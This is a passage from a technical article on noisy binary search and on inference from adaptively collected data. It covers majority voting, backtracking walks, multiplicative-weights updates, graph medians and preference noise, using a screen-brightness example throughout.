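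The player beats the product bound by holding back ball 1 until all the other balls share a bin. With eight bins, each attempt at this succeeds with probability 1 in 262,144. The product bound gives the same probability for ball 1 then landing on the six balls left there. But the player can keep trying until the other balls share a bin, and the actual probability is then 1/8.

The product bound would hold for a throw fixed in advance, but it fails when the throw's timing depends on what has already happened. Kuszmaul and Qi point out a related error in the same proof, which treats the number of times each ball is thrown as constant even though the player decides it along the way. Treating N as fixed in the repeated comparison would be the same mistake.

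A search procedure can make this mistake too. Suppose the learner keeps comparing 512 and 513 and discards the lower half of the scale as soon as it gets five "higher" answers in a row. If the favourite is at 300, five answers chosen in advance are all wrong with probability 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But the rule checks every five consecutive answers, so over 200 questions the probability of at least one run of five wrong answers is about 5%.

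Waiting doesn't help the player much in the ball game, because throws spent waiting count towards M. Kuszmaul and Qi show that the total delay is at most 3M + 2P ln(1/δ), except with probability δ. The original bound was of order M + P log P + P log(1/δ), so the corrected bound is slightly stronger. This preserves Blumofe and Leiserson's main result that the expected running time on P processors is at most T₁/P + O(T∞), where T₁ is the time on one processor and T∞ is the time with unlimited processors.

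### Four repairs

A proof can fix the group of answers in advance by using the first 20 answers to a question instead of however many the learner collected. Shin and colleagues describe a table with one column per question, filled with answers before the session starts. Each time the learner asks a question, it uncovers the next entry in that column. The first 20 entries in a column are independent whatever the learner does, even if it uncovers only three of them.

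If the proof needs all the answers to a question, it can apply a Chernoff bound to the first n entries for every possible n and take a union bound. Suppose the error rate is 0.2 and the bad event is that at least 30% of the answers are wrong. If the number of answers is fixed, 164 answers bring the bound down to 0.01. If the number could be anything from m upwards, the bounds add up to about 36·e^(−0.0282m), and m has to be at least 291 to bring the total down to 0.01.

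Let Bₜ be 1 if question t falls in the region of interest and 0 otherwise, so that questions outside the region add nothing to the sum of Bₜ(Xₜ − p). The learner chooses each question before hearing its answer, so the history determines Bₜ, and the sum is a supermartingale.

This repair can avoid the cost of the union bound over sizes. Let N now be the number of answers in the region so far and E the number of wrong ones. With λ as in the relative-entropy bound and c = ln(1 − p + p·e^λ), the quantity e^(λE − cN) starts at 1, and its expected value never rises. Whenever N ≥ m and E ≥ qN, it is at least e^(m·D(q‖p)). So

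P(at some moment, N ≥ m and E ≥ qN) ≤ e^(−m·D(q‖p)).

In the example, 164 answers are again enough. This is consistent with the average share of 0.40 in the repeated comparison, because short visits produce that average and the bound is very loose for small m.

The switch has to be set before the answer arrives. It can select questions between 301 and 600, but not the rightmost question, because which one is rightmost depends on later questions. It also can't select the interval from k to i in Lemma 2.6, which depends on the final probabilities. A union bound over all intervals would cover that case, but 1,023 neighbouring comparisons form about 524,000 intervals, which raises the number of answers needed from 164 to about 630.

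The proof by Dereniowski and colleagues avoids that problem by bounding only the total number of errors in the session. This is usually the cleanest option when the rest of the argument allows it, but it is weak if the proof depends on a small region. For example, a limit of 60 errors in 200 answers doesn't rule out a region of 40 answers that are all wrong.

### Averages from adaptive data

The same selection effect distorts averages, which matters when a learner wants to report how much someone likes an option. Suppose a person likes a certain kind of reply half the time. The learner shows one such reply, and shows a second only if the person liked the first. If a like counts as 1 and a dislike as 0, the average is 0 with probability 0.5, 0.5 with probability 0.25, and 1 with probability 0.25. The expected average is 0.375, below the true 0.5.

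*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains the asymmetry. An option with a lucky start gets more trials, which move its average back towards the true value. An option with an unlucky start gets few further trials, so its average stays too low.

Shin and colleagues give an exact formula for the bias. If μ̂ is the average for an option and N the number of times the learner tried it, then

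E[μ̂] − μ = −Cov(μ̂, N) / E[N].

In the example with the replies, the average tends to be higher when there are more trials, so the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. When the learner leaves after the first mistake, shorter visits have a higher share of errors, so the covariance is negative and the bias is positive. The formula holds because the expected sum of the results is μ·E[N], provided E[N] is finite.

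Shin and colleagues call the 2017 paper's title misleading for practitioners, because the paper's result covers only an option picked in advance and a fixed stopping time. Trying successful options more often pushes averages down, but stopping when the results look good pushes them up, and so does reporting the option with the highest average. A reader who knows only about the negative bias might take the winner's average as a cautious estimate. Shin and colleagues prove that this average is biased upward for lil'UCB, a standard algorithm for finding the best option.

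The bias can also be slow to disappear. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) analyses UCB1, which adds a bonus to each option's average so far, with larger bonuses for options tried less often, and always tries the option with the highest total. The ratio of the bias to the standard error shrinks only as 1/√(log T) over T trials, except for an option that is the single best. Going from a thousand trials to a million therefore reduces this ratio by only about 30%.

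The bias distorts confidence intervals and tests most when several options tie for best. Each of them gets a large share of the trials, so its average looks precise, but the bias is still almost comparable to the standard error. More exploration reduces the bias but uses more trials on inferior options.

A common correction weights each result by the inverse of the probability that the learner would try that option at that moment. Wang and colleagues note that this doesn't work for UCB1, because its deterministic choices make many of those probabilities zero. They suggest correcting the bias with their formula instead. If the respondent has the patience, a simpler remedy is to choose an option first and then estimate its value from a fixed number of new answers.

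## Repeating every question and taking the majority answer

The simplest way to search with noisy answers is to start with a procedure that works when every answer is right, ask each of its questions m times, and use the majority answer. This method fixes m before looking at any answers, the same precaution that protects an estimate from selection effects. An odd m rules out ties.

### How many repeats

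A majority of m answers is wrong only if at least m/2 of them are wrong. The expected number of errors is at most pm, so this is an excess of at least εm, and the additive Chernoff bound gives

P(wrong majority) ≤ e^(−2(εm)²/m) = e^(−2ε²m).

If the procedure asks at most K questions, the union bound lets each majority fail with probability δ/K. Solving e^(−2ε²m) ≤ δ/K gives

m ≥ ln(K/δ) / (2ε²).

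In the brightness example, binary search asks ten questions, so each majority may fail with probability at most 0.001. The formula gives m = 39 answers per question, or 390 in total. The relative-entropy bound replaces 2ε² = 0.18 with D(½‖0.2) = 0.223, which reduces m to 31 and the total to 310.

Both bounds ask for more than the task needs. The exact chance of a wrong majority is the binomial sum

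Σ C(m, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(m − i), over all i above m/2.

For p = 0.2 this is 0.0016 at m = 19 and 0.00097 at m = 21, so 21 repeats are enough. The last column below gives the true chance that binary search misses the favourite if every answer has an error rate of exactly 0.2.

| How the learner sets m | Repeats | Answers in all | True failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's bound | 39 | 390 | 0.00013 |
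| Relative-entropy bound | 31 | 310 | 0.0009 |
| Exact binomial sum | 21 | 210 | 0.0097 |

A designer with a computer should therefore use the binomial sum. By the coupling argument, the sum remains valid when p is only an upper bound on the error rate. The formulas are more useful for seeing how the number of answers needed grows.

*Noisy Sorting Capacity* (Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2022) uses a lower limit that shows how loose the relative-entropy bound can be. When m is even and a tie counts as wrong, the bound is at most √(2m) times the true probability, or about 8 times for m = 30. When m is odd, this factor is roughly twice as large.

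The number of repeats, m, has to grow with K. Merge sort, a standard method of ranking items by comparing pairs, needs up to 9,217 comparisons for 1,024 options. With 21 repeats each, about nine of the majorities would be wrong on average. More generally, if the average number of repeats stays fixed as the list gets longer, the failure probability can't go to zero. But m grows slowly. For 9,217 comparisons, Hoeffding's bound gives m = 77 and the exact sum gives m = 51, so about 900 times as many questions need only two to two and a half times as many repeats.

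### Why the guarantee carries over

Imagine a second copy of the procedure that receives perfect answers. Both copies start with the same question. If the first majority is right, they have the same history and choose the same second question, and so on. As long as every majority is right, the noisy run is identical to the noiseless one and returns the same result. (If the procedure tosses coins, both copies use the same tosses.)

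The probability that any majority is wrong is at most δ, even when the procedure chooses questions based on earlier answers. Let Fᵢ be the event that the i-th majority is taken and is the first wrong one. The procedure chooses question i before its repeats begin, so given any history, the majority is wrong with probability at most δ/K, and P(Fᵢ) ≤ δ/K. Some majority is wrong exactly when one of F₁, …, F_K occurs, and the probabilities of these K events sum to at most δ.

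The proof counts any wrong majority as a failure. This is accurate for binary search, because one wrong majority permanently discards the favourite. Other procedures sometimes reach the right result despite a wrong majority, so their true failure probability is even further below the proven bound.

### Counting the questions when replies are wrong

Before the first wrong majority, the run can't be longer than a noiseless run, so a bound on the noiseless run is enough to control correctness failures. It isn't enough to control efficiency failures, because after a wrong majority the procedure may receive replies that contradict each other, and the noiseless analysis doesn't bound how long it will then continue.

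Suppose a learner ranks n options by going through the list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, and starting again until a full pass needs no swap. With perfect answers, it finishes within n passes. With noisy answers, a single wrong majority answer in a pass over a correctly sorted list causes a swap and therefore another pass, so for some sequences of replies the learner never stops.

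The budget mK is therefore guaranteed only if K limits the number of questions for every possible sequence of replies, including wrong ones. Binary search meets this condition because it halves the range ten times whatever the person answers. If a procedure has no such limit, the designer can stop it after as many majorities as the longest noiseless run would need and return the current guess. This does not reduce reliability, because it cuts short only runs in which a majority answer was already wrong.

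### Finding the best combination of settings

Richtárik and Mahran used this reduction in November 2026 for a much harder search. Suppose x lists d settings, such as brightness, contrast and colour, and f(x) measures how much the person dislikes the combination. The learner can only ask which of two combinations has the lower f. Their method assumes that f is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and that its slope changes at a rate of at most L. It starts within distance R of the best combination and should end with f within η of its lowest possible value.

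With perfect answers the method needs a number of comparisons of order

√A · (d log(2dA) + log²(2A)), where A = LR²/η.

Each round uses comparisons to estimate the direction in which f rises fastest, searches along the opposite direction, and then searches a plane. To extend the method to noisy replies, the appendix first proves that it makes at most N comparisons whatever the replies are. This holds because all its loops have a fixed length and the intervals it bisects never become empty, even when the replies contradict each other.

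The noise model caps the error rate at a known p whatever the history, even for repeated questions about the same pair and for pairs with almost equal values. The method then takes majorities of r replies, where r is the smallest odd number that is at least ln(N/δ)/(2ε²). The total is at most

N · (2 + ln(N/δ) / (2ε²)),

which is of order d√A/ε² apart from logarithmic factors. An earlier method for the same noise model needed order dA/ε², so for high accuracy the saving is large.

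The explicit budget, however, is far too large for a human respondent. For ten settings and A = 100, the appendix's formula for N gives about nine million comparisons, nearly all of them in the plane searches. With p = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, each comparison needs 115 repeats, for a total of about a billion answers. These are worst-case figures, and the result is about how the number of answers grows with d and A.

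Richtárik and Mahran point out that the reduction fails if answers approach coin tosses as the two values get closer. Then no p below 1/2 bounds the error rate on every question, so no fixed number of repeats is enough.

That limitation matters especially for preference questions, because a good search concentrates on close calls. In *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Teh and Goldberg (2026) consider a developer who splits traffic at random between versions of an AI system and asks each stakeholder whether a proposed split is acceptable. A safety team might reject a split with too many harmful replies, and a customer team might reject one with too many refusals. The learner looks for the splits at which a stakeholder's answer changes from yes to no. Teh and Goldberg first assume exact answers, then extend their main guarantees to answers flipped independently at random. They consider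 exact answers most appropriate when an automated test with a fixed pass mark decides, and note that human reviewers may be uncertain near their boundaries. The learner asks many of its questions near those boundaries, so assuming a constant error rate would be optimistic for human reviewers.

### The extra logarithm

Majority voting raises the number of questions from K to order K log(K/δ) when the error rate is constant. Binary search takes K = log₂ n questions, so the extra factor is log log n. Sorting takes order n log n questions, so the extra factor is log n. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* gives the total for sorting with majority voting as order n log² n, although order n log n is possible.

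The extra factor is unavoidable for some tasks. Suppose a learner asks a person about each of n films to find out whether the number they like is even. One wrong verdict reverses the result, so every verdict has to be right, and Feige and colleagues proved that this takes order n log(n/δ) questions. If the learner only wants to know whether the person likes any of the films, order n log(1/δ) questions are enough.

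Gu and colleagues connect this difference to a function's *total influence* I, the average number of inputs that would each change the result if flipped, taken over all possible combinations of inputs. They prove that computing the function takes at least on the order of I log I noisy questions. For the even-or-odd task, I equals n, and repetition is optimal up to a constant factor. For the "any film" task, I is tiny when there are many films, because almost every combination includes several liked ones.

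Repeating some comparisons more than others can remove the logarithm. Feige and colleagues describe a knockout tournament for finding the best of N options, with one comparison per pair in the first round, three in the second, five in the third and so on. Most pairs meet in the early rounds, when each pair is compared only a few times, so the total stays below 3N comparisons. The best option plays only one opponent per round, and its chance of losing shrinks from round to round, so the sum of these chances stays bounded however large N is.

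### Walking back from a mistake

Feige and colleagues avoid the extra factor by letting binary search return to ranges it has discarded. Their search walks on a tree whose root is the full range, 1 to 1,024, and where each range has its two halves as children. At each step the learner does the following:

1. It checks that the favourite lies in the current range by asking about the range's two ends.
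2. If either check fails, it goes back to the parent range.
3. If both succeed, it asks about the middle and moves to the half that the answer indicates.

If the favourite is 300, a wrong first answer leads to the range 513 to 1,024. The next check compares 512 with 513 again. The person will probably say "lower", and the learner then goes back to the full range.

A range with a single candidate can't be halved, so the tree continues below it with a long chain of copies of that range. The learner moves down the chain when the checks succeed and up when they fail. The chain works as a counter, so a learner that has found the favourite moves far enough down that a few wrong answers can't take it back out.

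From any position, exactly one move leads towards the chain below the favourite. If each step makes that move with probability at least 2/3, the walk ends in the right chain whenever good steps outnumber bad ones by enough to cover the tree's depth, log₂ n. A Chernoff bound on the bad steps shows that order log(n/δ) steps are enough. Each question needs to be repeated only a constant number of times, because a later good step can cancel a bad one.

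For 1,024 candidates, however, the walk needs more answers than repetition. With three answers per comparison, a majority is wrong with probability 0.104, and all three comparisons in a step are right with probability 0.896³, about 0.72. Getting the failure probability below 0.01 then takes about 60 steps of up to nine answers each, or up to 540 answers, compared with 210 for repetition with the exact value of m. The same calculation for 2¹⁰⁰ candidates gives about 2,800 answers for the walk and 3,100 for repetition.

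The walk depends on a quick test for earlier mistakes. In *Computational Geometry with Probabilistically Noisy Primitive Operations*, Eppstein, Goodrich and Sridhar (2025) extend the walk from trees to any network of decisions without loops, provided that a constant number of comparisons is enough to check whether the search is still on the right path. In binary search, comparing the target with the two ends of the range provides this check. Other problems need their own test, and for some, such as finding the closest pair among n points, Eppstein and colleagues show that the logarithmic overhead is unavoidable.

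They also warn against using the walk when several results along the path would be acceptable. Their version stops once it has stayed in one place long enough. In their counterexample, noisy answers keep pushing the walk from one acceptable result to the next before it can stop, so it takes far more steps than the usual bound allows.

Experiments in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* confirm that an algorithm with a better growth rate may not need fewer answers at realistic sizes. The paper compares plain repetition with two algorithms that Richard Karp and Robert Kleinberg published in 2007 for a version of the problem in which error rates may vary. Both avoid the log log n factor. With 1,000 candidates and an error rate of 0.4, their backtracking algorithm needed more than 2.9 million answers, while every other method needed fewer than 6,000. Their second algorithm,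 which adjusts a weight for every candidate, came much closer to repetition but still needed more answers in every test. By the paper's estimate, it would need fewer only if the natural logarithm of log₂ n exceeded 31, far beyond any real list of candidates. The paper's own algorithm also weights every candidate but makes fuller use of each answer. It needed fewer answers than repetition above about 1,000 candidates, and with a billion candidates, repetition needed 2.3 times as many.

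## Updating the weight of every candidate after each answer

The *multiplicative weights* method updates its weights after every answer, whereas majority voting collects several answers to the same question before acting on them. Each of the n candidates starts with weight 1/n. After an answer, the learner multiplies the weight of every candidate that agrees with it by 1 − p and every other weight by p. The learner then asks the question that splits the total weight as evenly as possible. At the end, it returns the candidate with the most weight.

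If the error rate is exactly p and all candidates are equally likely at the start, the update is Bayes' rule. A candidate's share of the total weight is then the probability that it is the favourite, given the answers so far.

Suppose the favourite brightness is 300 and the first answer, comparing 512 with 513, is wrongly "higher". Settings 1 to 512 keep 20% of the weight, and the next question compares 704 with 705. Two correct answers, "lower" at 704 and "lower" at 584, raise the weight on settings 1 to 512 to 51%, so the fourth question is at 500. The search has returned to the correct half without a separate step for detecting mistakes.

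After T comparisons, a candidate that disagrees with c of the answers has weight p^c · (1 − p)^(T − c) / n. The heaviest candidate is therefore the one that disagrees with the fewest answers, whatever value of p the learner assumed. The assumed value affects only which questions the learner asks.

Horstein's 1963 scheme applies the same idea to a continuous scale. According to Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues, Waeber and others later showed that the expected distance between the scheme's estimate and the target shrinks exponentially with the number of questions.

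Only the ratios between weights matter, so we can double both factors and write them as 1 + 2ε and 1 − 2ε, which are 1.6 and 0.4 for p = 0.2. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* reports that Karp and Kleinberg used gentler factors of about 1 ± 0.6ε for error rates that vary with the question. With ε = 0.3 these are 1.18 and 0.82, so each answer shifts the weights much less. This probably explains part of their algorithm's poor performance compared with repetition.

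### Candidates as nodes of a graph

The method also works when the learner proposes a candidate and the person corrects it. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe represent the candidates as nodes of a graph, with an edge from s to s′ if the person may answer the proposal s by suggesting s′. Edges can have different lengths. The designer must choose the graph so that, if the proposal is wrong, every correct suggestion lies on a shortest path from the proposal to the target. The person doesn't need to know that the graph exists.

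For screen brightness, the graph is a path with 1,024 nodes. The learner shows setting 512, and the person says "just right", "brighter" or "darker". A correct "brighter" points to 513, which lies on the only route to any higher setting.

The graph is less obvious for film preferences. Suppose each candidate is a list of the films someone likes out of 20. The learner proposes a list, and the person points out one film that is wrongly included or left out. Each of the 2²⁰ possible lists is a node, and an edge joins two lists that differ in one film. Correcting a mistake brings the list one step closer to the person's true list, so the condition holds. If the person is known to fit one of 1,024 taste profiles, the learner gives weight only to those nodes, although it may still propose other lists.

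The same framework covers some ways of correcting a ranking. It also covers clustering, where the person says that two groups should be merged or that one should be split. In every case, Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe allow wrong replies to be arbitrary, even deliberately misleading, as long as each reply is correct with a fixed probability above 1/2.

### Why a weighted median halves the candidates

On a path, the learner should propose the setting with at most half of the weight on either side. In a general graph, the corresponding choice is a *weighted median*, a node q that minimises the weighted sum of distances to all candidates,

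Φ(q) = Σ w(u) · d(q, u).

Suppose the learner proposes q and the person suggests a neighbour v, at distance s from q. Let C be the set of candidates that agree with this reply, meaning every candidate c for which v lies on a shortest path from q to c. We want to show that C has at most half of the total weight W.

Compare the distances from v with those from q. Every candidate in C is closer to v by exactly s. Every other candidate is farther from v by at most s, because a route from v can always go back through q. So

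Φ(v) ≤ Φ(q) − s · w(C) + s · (W − w(C)).

C has at most half of the weight, i.e. w(C) ≤ W/2. Otherwise Φ(v) would be smaller than Φ(q), which is impossible because q minimises Φ.

In the film example, the median is the list that follows the weighted majority of candidates on each film. If the person corrects it on a film, only the candidates in the minority on that film agree with the correction. If every answer is correct, ten corrections are therefore enough to single out one of 1,024 candidates, however many films there are.

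The proof requires that every edge can be travelled in both directions. In a one-way cycle of n nodes, a correction always points to the next node, so it rules out only the proposed node, and Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues note that the search may need n − 1 questions. A weaker result holds if every edge belongs to a cycle at most c times as long as the edge itself. There is then always a proposal for which any correction leaves at most (c − 1)/c of the weight. Ordinary two-way edges have c = 2, which again gives one half, and the one-way cycle has c = n.

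Finding the median directly can take up to order n² operations per question, according to *An Efficient Noisy Binary Search in Graphs via Median Approximation*. The paper reduces this by drawing a random sample of candidates in proportion to their weights and choosing the candidate with the smallest total distance to the sample. With 8 ln n / s² draws, a correction leaves at most a share ½ + s of the weight, except with probability n⁻³. For 1,024 candidates and s = 0.05, that is about 22,000 draws, so sampling is only worthwhile for much larger graphs.

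An uneven split costs extra questions. In a bound by Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe, a learner whose proposals can leave a share β of the weight gains only

log₂(1/τ) − H(p) bits per answer, where τ = β(1 − p) + (1 − β)p.

At β = 1/2 this equals I(p). For p = 0.2, raising β from 1/2 to 0.55 lowers it from 0.278 to 0.194 bits and increases the leading term for 1,024 candidates from 36 questions to 52. Above about β = 0.68, the bound no longer guarantees any progress.

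### The proof: two lines that cross

We call a candidate *heavy* when it has at least half of the weight. Heavy candidates complicate the analysis because the total weight can fall more slowly. If a candidate has 90% of the weight and the person confirms it, the total falls only to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of its previous value, instead of 50%. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe therefore put every candidate that becomes heavy on a shortlist. They run the weighting procedure twice, the second time on the shortlist from the first run, and then test each remaining candidate by asking about it repeatedly.

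Dereniowski and colleagues found that measuring progress by the combined weight of all candidates except the heaviest makes these extra stages unnecessary. In the example, confirmation reduces this weight from 10% to 2% of the original total.

The learner always proposes a weighted median, which is the heavy candidate whenever there is one. If the person rejects a heavy candidate, the learner ignores the direction of the correction and counts every other candidate as agreeing with the reply. This throws away information but simplifies the proof.

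After T questions, the weight outside the heaviest candidate is at most 2^(−T), whatever the answers were. The proof divides the session into stretches with and without a heavy candidate, and starts a new stretch whenever a different candidate becomes heavy.

*No heavy candidate.* By the median lemma, at most half of the total W agrees with a correction. At most half agrees with "just right" too, because only the proposed candidate does. The new total is therefore at most

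(1 − p) · W/2 + p · W/2 = W/2.

Suppose the learner proposes a heavy candidate x throughout the stretch and receives k = a + b replies, of which a are confirmations and b are rejections. Together, these replies multiply the weight of x by (1 − p)^a · p^b and every other weight by p^a · (1 − p)^b.

- If x is no longer heavy at the end, there were more rejections than confirmations. Pair each confirmation with a rejection. Each pair multiplies every weight by p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, or one half per question. Now apply the remaining rejections one at a time. Before each of them x still has at least half of the weight, so the larger part is multiplied by p and the smaller by 1 − p, and the total at least halves. After k questions, the total is at most W/2^k.
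- If x is still heavy when the session ends, look at whichever multiplier has at least as many factors p as factors 1 − p. By the same pairing, it is at most 2^(−k). If it belongs to the other candidates, their weight is at most W/2^k. If it belongs to x, then x has weight at most W/2^k, and the others together weigh no more than x.

The total weight starts at 1, and each completed stretch of k questions reduces it by a factor of at least 2^k. Only the last stretch can end with a heavy candidate, and if it does, the bound holds for the total weight of the other candidates. This proves the first line.

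**The second line.** Every right answer multiplies the target's weight by 1 − p, and a wrong one multiplies it by p at worst. If S of the T answers are wrong, the target's weight w* satisfies

log₂ w* ≥ −log₂ n − H(p) · T − (S − pT) · log₂((1 − p)/p).

The target's weight starts at 1/n. If the number of errors S in T answers equals its expected value pT, the weight falls by an average of H(p) bits per question. Each additional error lowers it by another log₂((1 − p)/p) bits. By Hoeffding's inequality, the excess S − pT stays below √(T ln(1/δ)/2) with probability at least 1 − δ.

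**The crossing.** The first line falls by a full bit per question and the second by only H(p) bits, apart from the allowance for extra errors. The second line is therefore above the first once

I(p) · T ≥ log₂ n + log₂((1 − p)/p) · √(T ln(1/δ)/2).

At that point the target's weight exceeds the combined weight of all candidates except the heaviest. The target can't be one of those others, so it must be the heaviest candidate, which the learner returns.

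The proof uses probability only once, to bound the total number of wrong answers. The first line holds for every sequence of replies, even an adversary's, so it adds nothing to the failure probability, and the proof needs no union bound over questions. The proof also works when p is only an upper bound on the error rate, because the tail bound still holds in that case.

### The budget for 1,024 settings

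For p = 0.2, each extra error costs log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With n = 1,024 and δ = 0.01, the condition becomes

0.278 · T ≥ 10 + 3.03 · √T.

Solving this quadratic equation in √T gives T = 184.01, so the budget is about 184 questions (185 if we round up). The information-theoretic lower bound is about 36.

At the crossing, the target has gained about 51 bits on the first line. Ten of these identify the favourite among 1,024 settings, and the other 41 cover bad luck. The learner expects about 37 wrong answers out of 184 but has to allow for 20.6 more, each of which lowers the gain by two bits. Without this margin, the lines would cross at 36 questions, so the deviation term accounts for the other 148.

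Much of that reserve is unnecessary, because Hoeffding's inequality is loose here. The proof can fail only if at least 58 of the 184 answers are wrong, and the exact probability of that is 0.00015, far below the permitted 0.01. Using the relative-entropy bound reduces the budget to 149 questions, and using the exact binomial probability reduces it to 107, which is still three times the floor.

The deviation term matters less when there are more candidates, because it grows roughly with the square root of T. For 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, Hoeffding's version gives 635 questions against a floor of 360. In general, the budget is

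(log₂ n + O(√(log n · log(1/δ))) + O(log(1/δ))) / I(p).

Some excess over log₂ n / I(p) is unavoidable. Dereniowski and colleagues cite a more detailed lower limit from *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, which adds

log₂(1/δ) / ((1 − 2p) · log₂((1 − p)/p))

to the earlier (1 − δ) log₂ n / I(p). For the running example this raises the limit from 36 to about 41, again ignoring terms that matter less as n grows. It applies to the average number of comparisons, so it also covers learners that stop early when the answers are clear. Dereniowski and colleagues know of no lower limit for a fixed budget that captures the smaller terms in n. It is therefore unclear from these results how far a better procedure could bring the figure of 107 down.

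### Comparisons that never say "this is the one"

The proof requires answers that confirm or reject a single candidate. Comparing two neighbouring settings can't produce such an answer, because the result always applies to a setting together with all the settings on one side of it.

Suppose setting 300 has 60% of the weight, the settings below it have 30% and those above it have 10%. Comparing 299 with 300 splits the weight 30 to 70, and comparing 300 with 301 splits it 90 to 10. Every other comparison is less even than one of these. If the answer to either comparison is "lower", the weight outside 300 falls from 0.40 to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.26. The first line would require it to fall to 0.20, so that line no longer holds for every sequence of answers.

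In their 2021 version, Dereniowski and colleagues solved this with a second phase. The learner picks a central candidate, repeats the comparison at that candidate a predetermined number of times, and then moves it to a shortlist. From then on, the learner chooses questions using only the weight outside the shortlist. When the first phase ends, the shortlist has on the order of log³ n + log³(1/δ) candidates and very probably includes the target. The backtracking search of Feige and colleagues then finds the target. This adds on the order of (log log n + log(1/δ))/I(p) questions, so the leading term of the budget stays the same.

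The repeats keep the shortlist short when answers are unreliable. At p = 0.2, the prescribed number of repeats is one, so each question in the first phase adds a candidate to the list.

The main open question in the 2021 version was whether a single phase of weight updates is enough. The final version, which Dereniowski and colleagues published in 2025, shows that it is. The learner finds the two comparisons closest to an even split and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the split even on average. In the example, it compares 299 with 300 two times out of three and 300 with 301 otherwise. The average share of weight below the cut is then 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.5.

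Always asking the more even of the two questions would not be enough. If the favourite is above 300, comparing 299 with 300 leaves an average of 57% of the total weight, comparing 300 with 301 leaves 36%, and the random mixture of the two leaves exactly 50%.

The idea of randomising between the two comparisons comes from Burnashev and Zigangirov's 1974 paper. Dereniowski and colleagues suspect that algorithms researchers overlooked that paper because it was available only in Russian until recently. Pelc's survey doesn't mention it.

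With plain comparisons, probability enters the proof twice. The weight outside the target at least halves *on average* with each question, so its expected value after T questions is at most 2^(−T). By Markov's inequality, it exceeds (2/δ) · 2^(−T) with probability at most δ/2. The bound on wrong answers uses the other δ/2, and the budget condition becomes

I(p) · T > log₂ n + log₂(2/δ) + log₂((1 − p)/p) · √(T ln(2/δ)/2).

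For the running example, Markov's inequality adds 7.6 bits, and the stricter bound on errors adds a little more. The table gives the resulting budgets for both kinds of question.

| Bound on the number of wrong answers | Proposals that the person can confirm | Plain comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 184 | 248 |
| Relative entropy | 149 | 205 |
| Exact binomial probability | 107 | 159 |

The condition above uses Hoeffding's inequality, as earlier versions of the paper did, and is valid for every p. The final version replaces T/2 under the square root with 2p(1 − p)T, which gives a smaller budget when p is below 1/2. However, the tail bound behind this change can fail at low error rates. For 100 answers with p = 0.01, it gives an upper limit of 0.0003 on the probability of five or more errors, but the true probability is 0.0034.

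Repetition, which also uses plain comparisons, needed 390 answers with Hoeffding's bound and 210 with the exact binomial probability. The gap between repetition and weighting widens as the number of candidates grows. For 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, weighting needs 696 answers even with Hoeffding's bound, while repetition needs about 3,100 and the backtracking walk about 2,800.

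## When close options draw less reliable answers

The budgets so far assume that one limit on the error rate, below 1/2, holds for every comparison. But people answer some comparisons less reliably than others. In an experiment reported in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015), participants answered the same questions several times, sometimes in a row and after a warning that the question would repeat. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reports that 71% of participants changed their answers even when the repeats came in a row after a warning, almost only on questions where neither option was clearly better. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* (Lee and Pezzulo, 2026) describes as a robust finding that people decide less predictably, and more slowly, between options of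 similar value.

Closeness is only one cause of inconsistency, and may not be the main one. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* covers choices from a continuous range of options. It reports that harder choices were more inconsistent, but that difficulty accounted for only 1.4% of the variation.

Close options, however, take many repeated questions to compare reliably. Suppose the favourite brightness is 300 and errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the score gap between two options equal to a hundredth of the difference between their squared distances from the favourite. The last column of the table shows how many repeats are enough, by Hoeffding's inequality, to keep the probability of a wrong majority at or below 0.01.

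| Settings compared | Probability of "lower" | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 200 and 201 | 0.120 | 16 |
| 280 and 281 | 0.404 | 249 |
| 300 and 301 | 0.5025 | about 368,000 |
| 320 and 321 | 0.601 | 226 |
| 400 and 401 | 0.882 | 16 |
| 512 and 513 | 0.986 | 10 |

A search for the exact favourite has to settle the comparison in the third row. It needs even more answers because the learner doesn't know in advance how close the options are. *Noisy binary search and its applications* (Karp and Kleinberg, 2007) proves that no procedure can find the more likely side of every unfair coin with an expected number of tosses below order log log(1/ε)/ε², where ε is the coin's unknown distance from 1/2. If two options are exactly tied, neither is the right answer.

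The solution is to accept any option that is good enough. Luong, Dinh and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Nearly Optimal Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with 1-Bit Feedback*, which looks for the best of several options using yes-or-no answers. Their procedures can stop after ruling out every option that is worse than the best by more than a chosen amount, so they don't have to separate near ties.

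### Coins in increasing order

Karp and Kleinberg describe the search as a problem about coins. There are n coins, ordered by their probabilities of heads, p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ pₙ. The learner knows the order but not the probabilities, and can toss any coin at any time. Given a target τ and a tolerance ε, it must find two neighbouring coins for which the interval from pᵢ to pᵢ₊₁ contains τ or comes within ε of it.

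For screen brightness, coin i is the comparison of settings i and i + 1, and heads means "lower". The table shows a few of the 1,023 coins. We add a coin at the bottom of the scale that always lands tails and one at the top that always lands heads, so that each setting lies between two coins. With τ = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, every setting from 280 to 320 is a good answer. The tolerance ε is now the smallest margin that the learner needs to detect. Any comparison outside the good region has a margin of at least ε, while those inside may be arbitrarily close to a fair coin toss.

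The model works without a specific formula for the errors. Bradley–Terry gives increasing probabilities, and so does a constant error rate, where every coin's probability is 1/2 − ε below the favourite and 1/2 + ε above it.

A good answer in this sense is a setting where the person barely minds moving one step. If single steps are too small to notice anywhere on the scale, every setting qualifies, so the guarantee is worthless. The designer should then compare settings farther apart, such as i and i + 20. The probabilities still increase with i, but they cross 1/2 where the favourite is halfway between the two settings.

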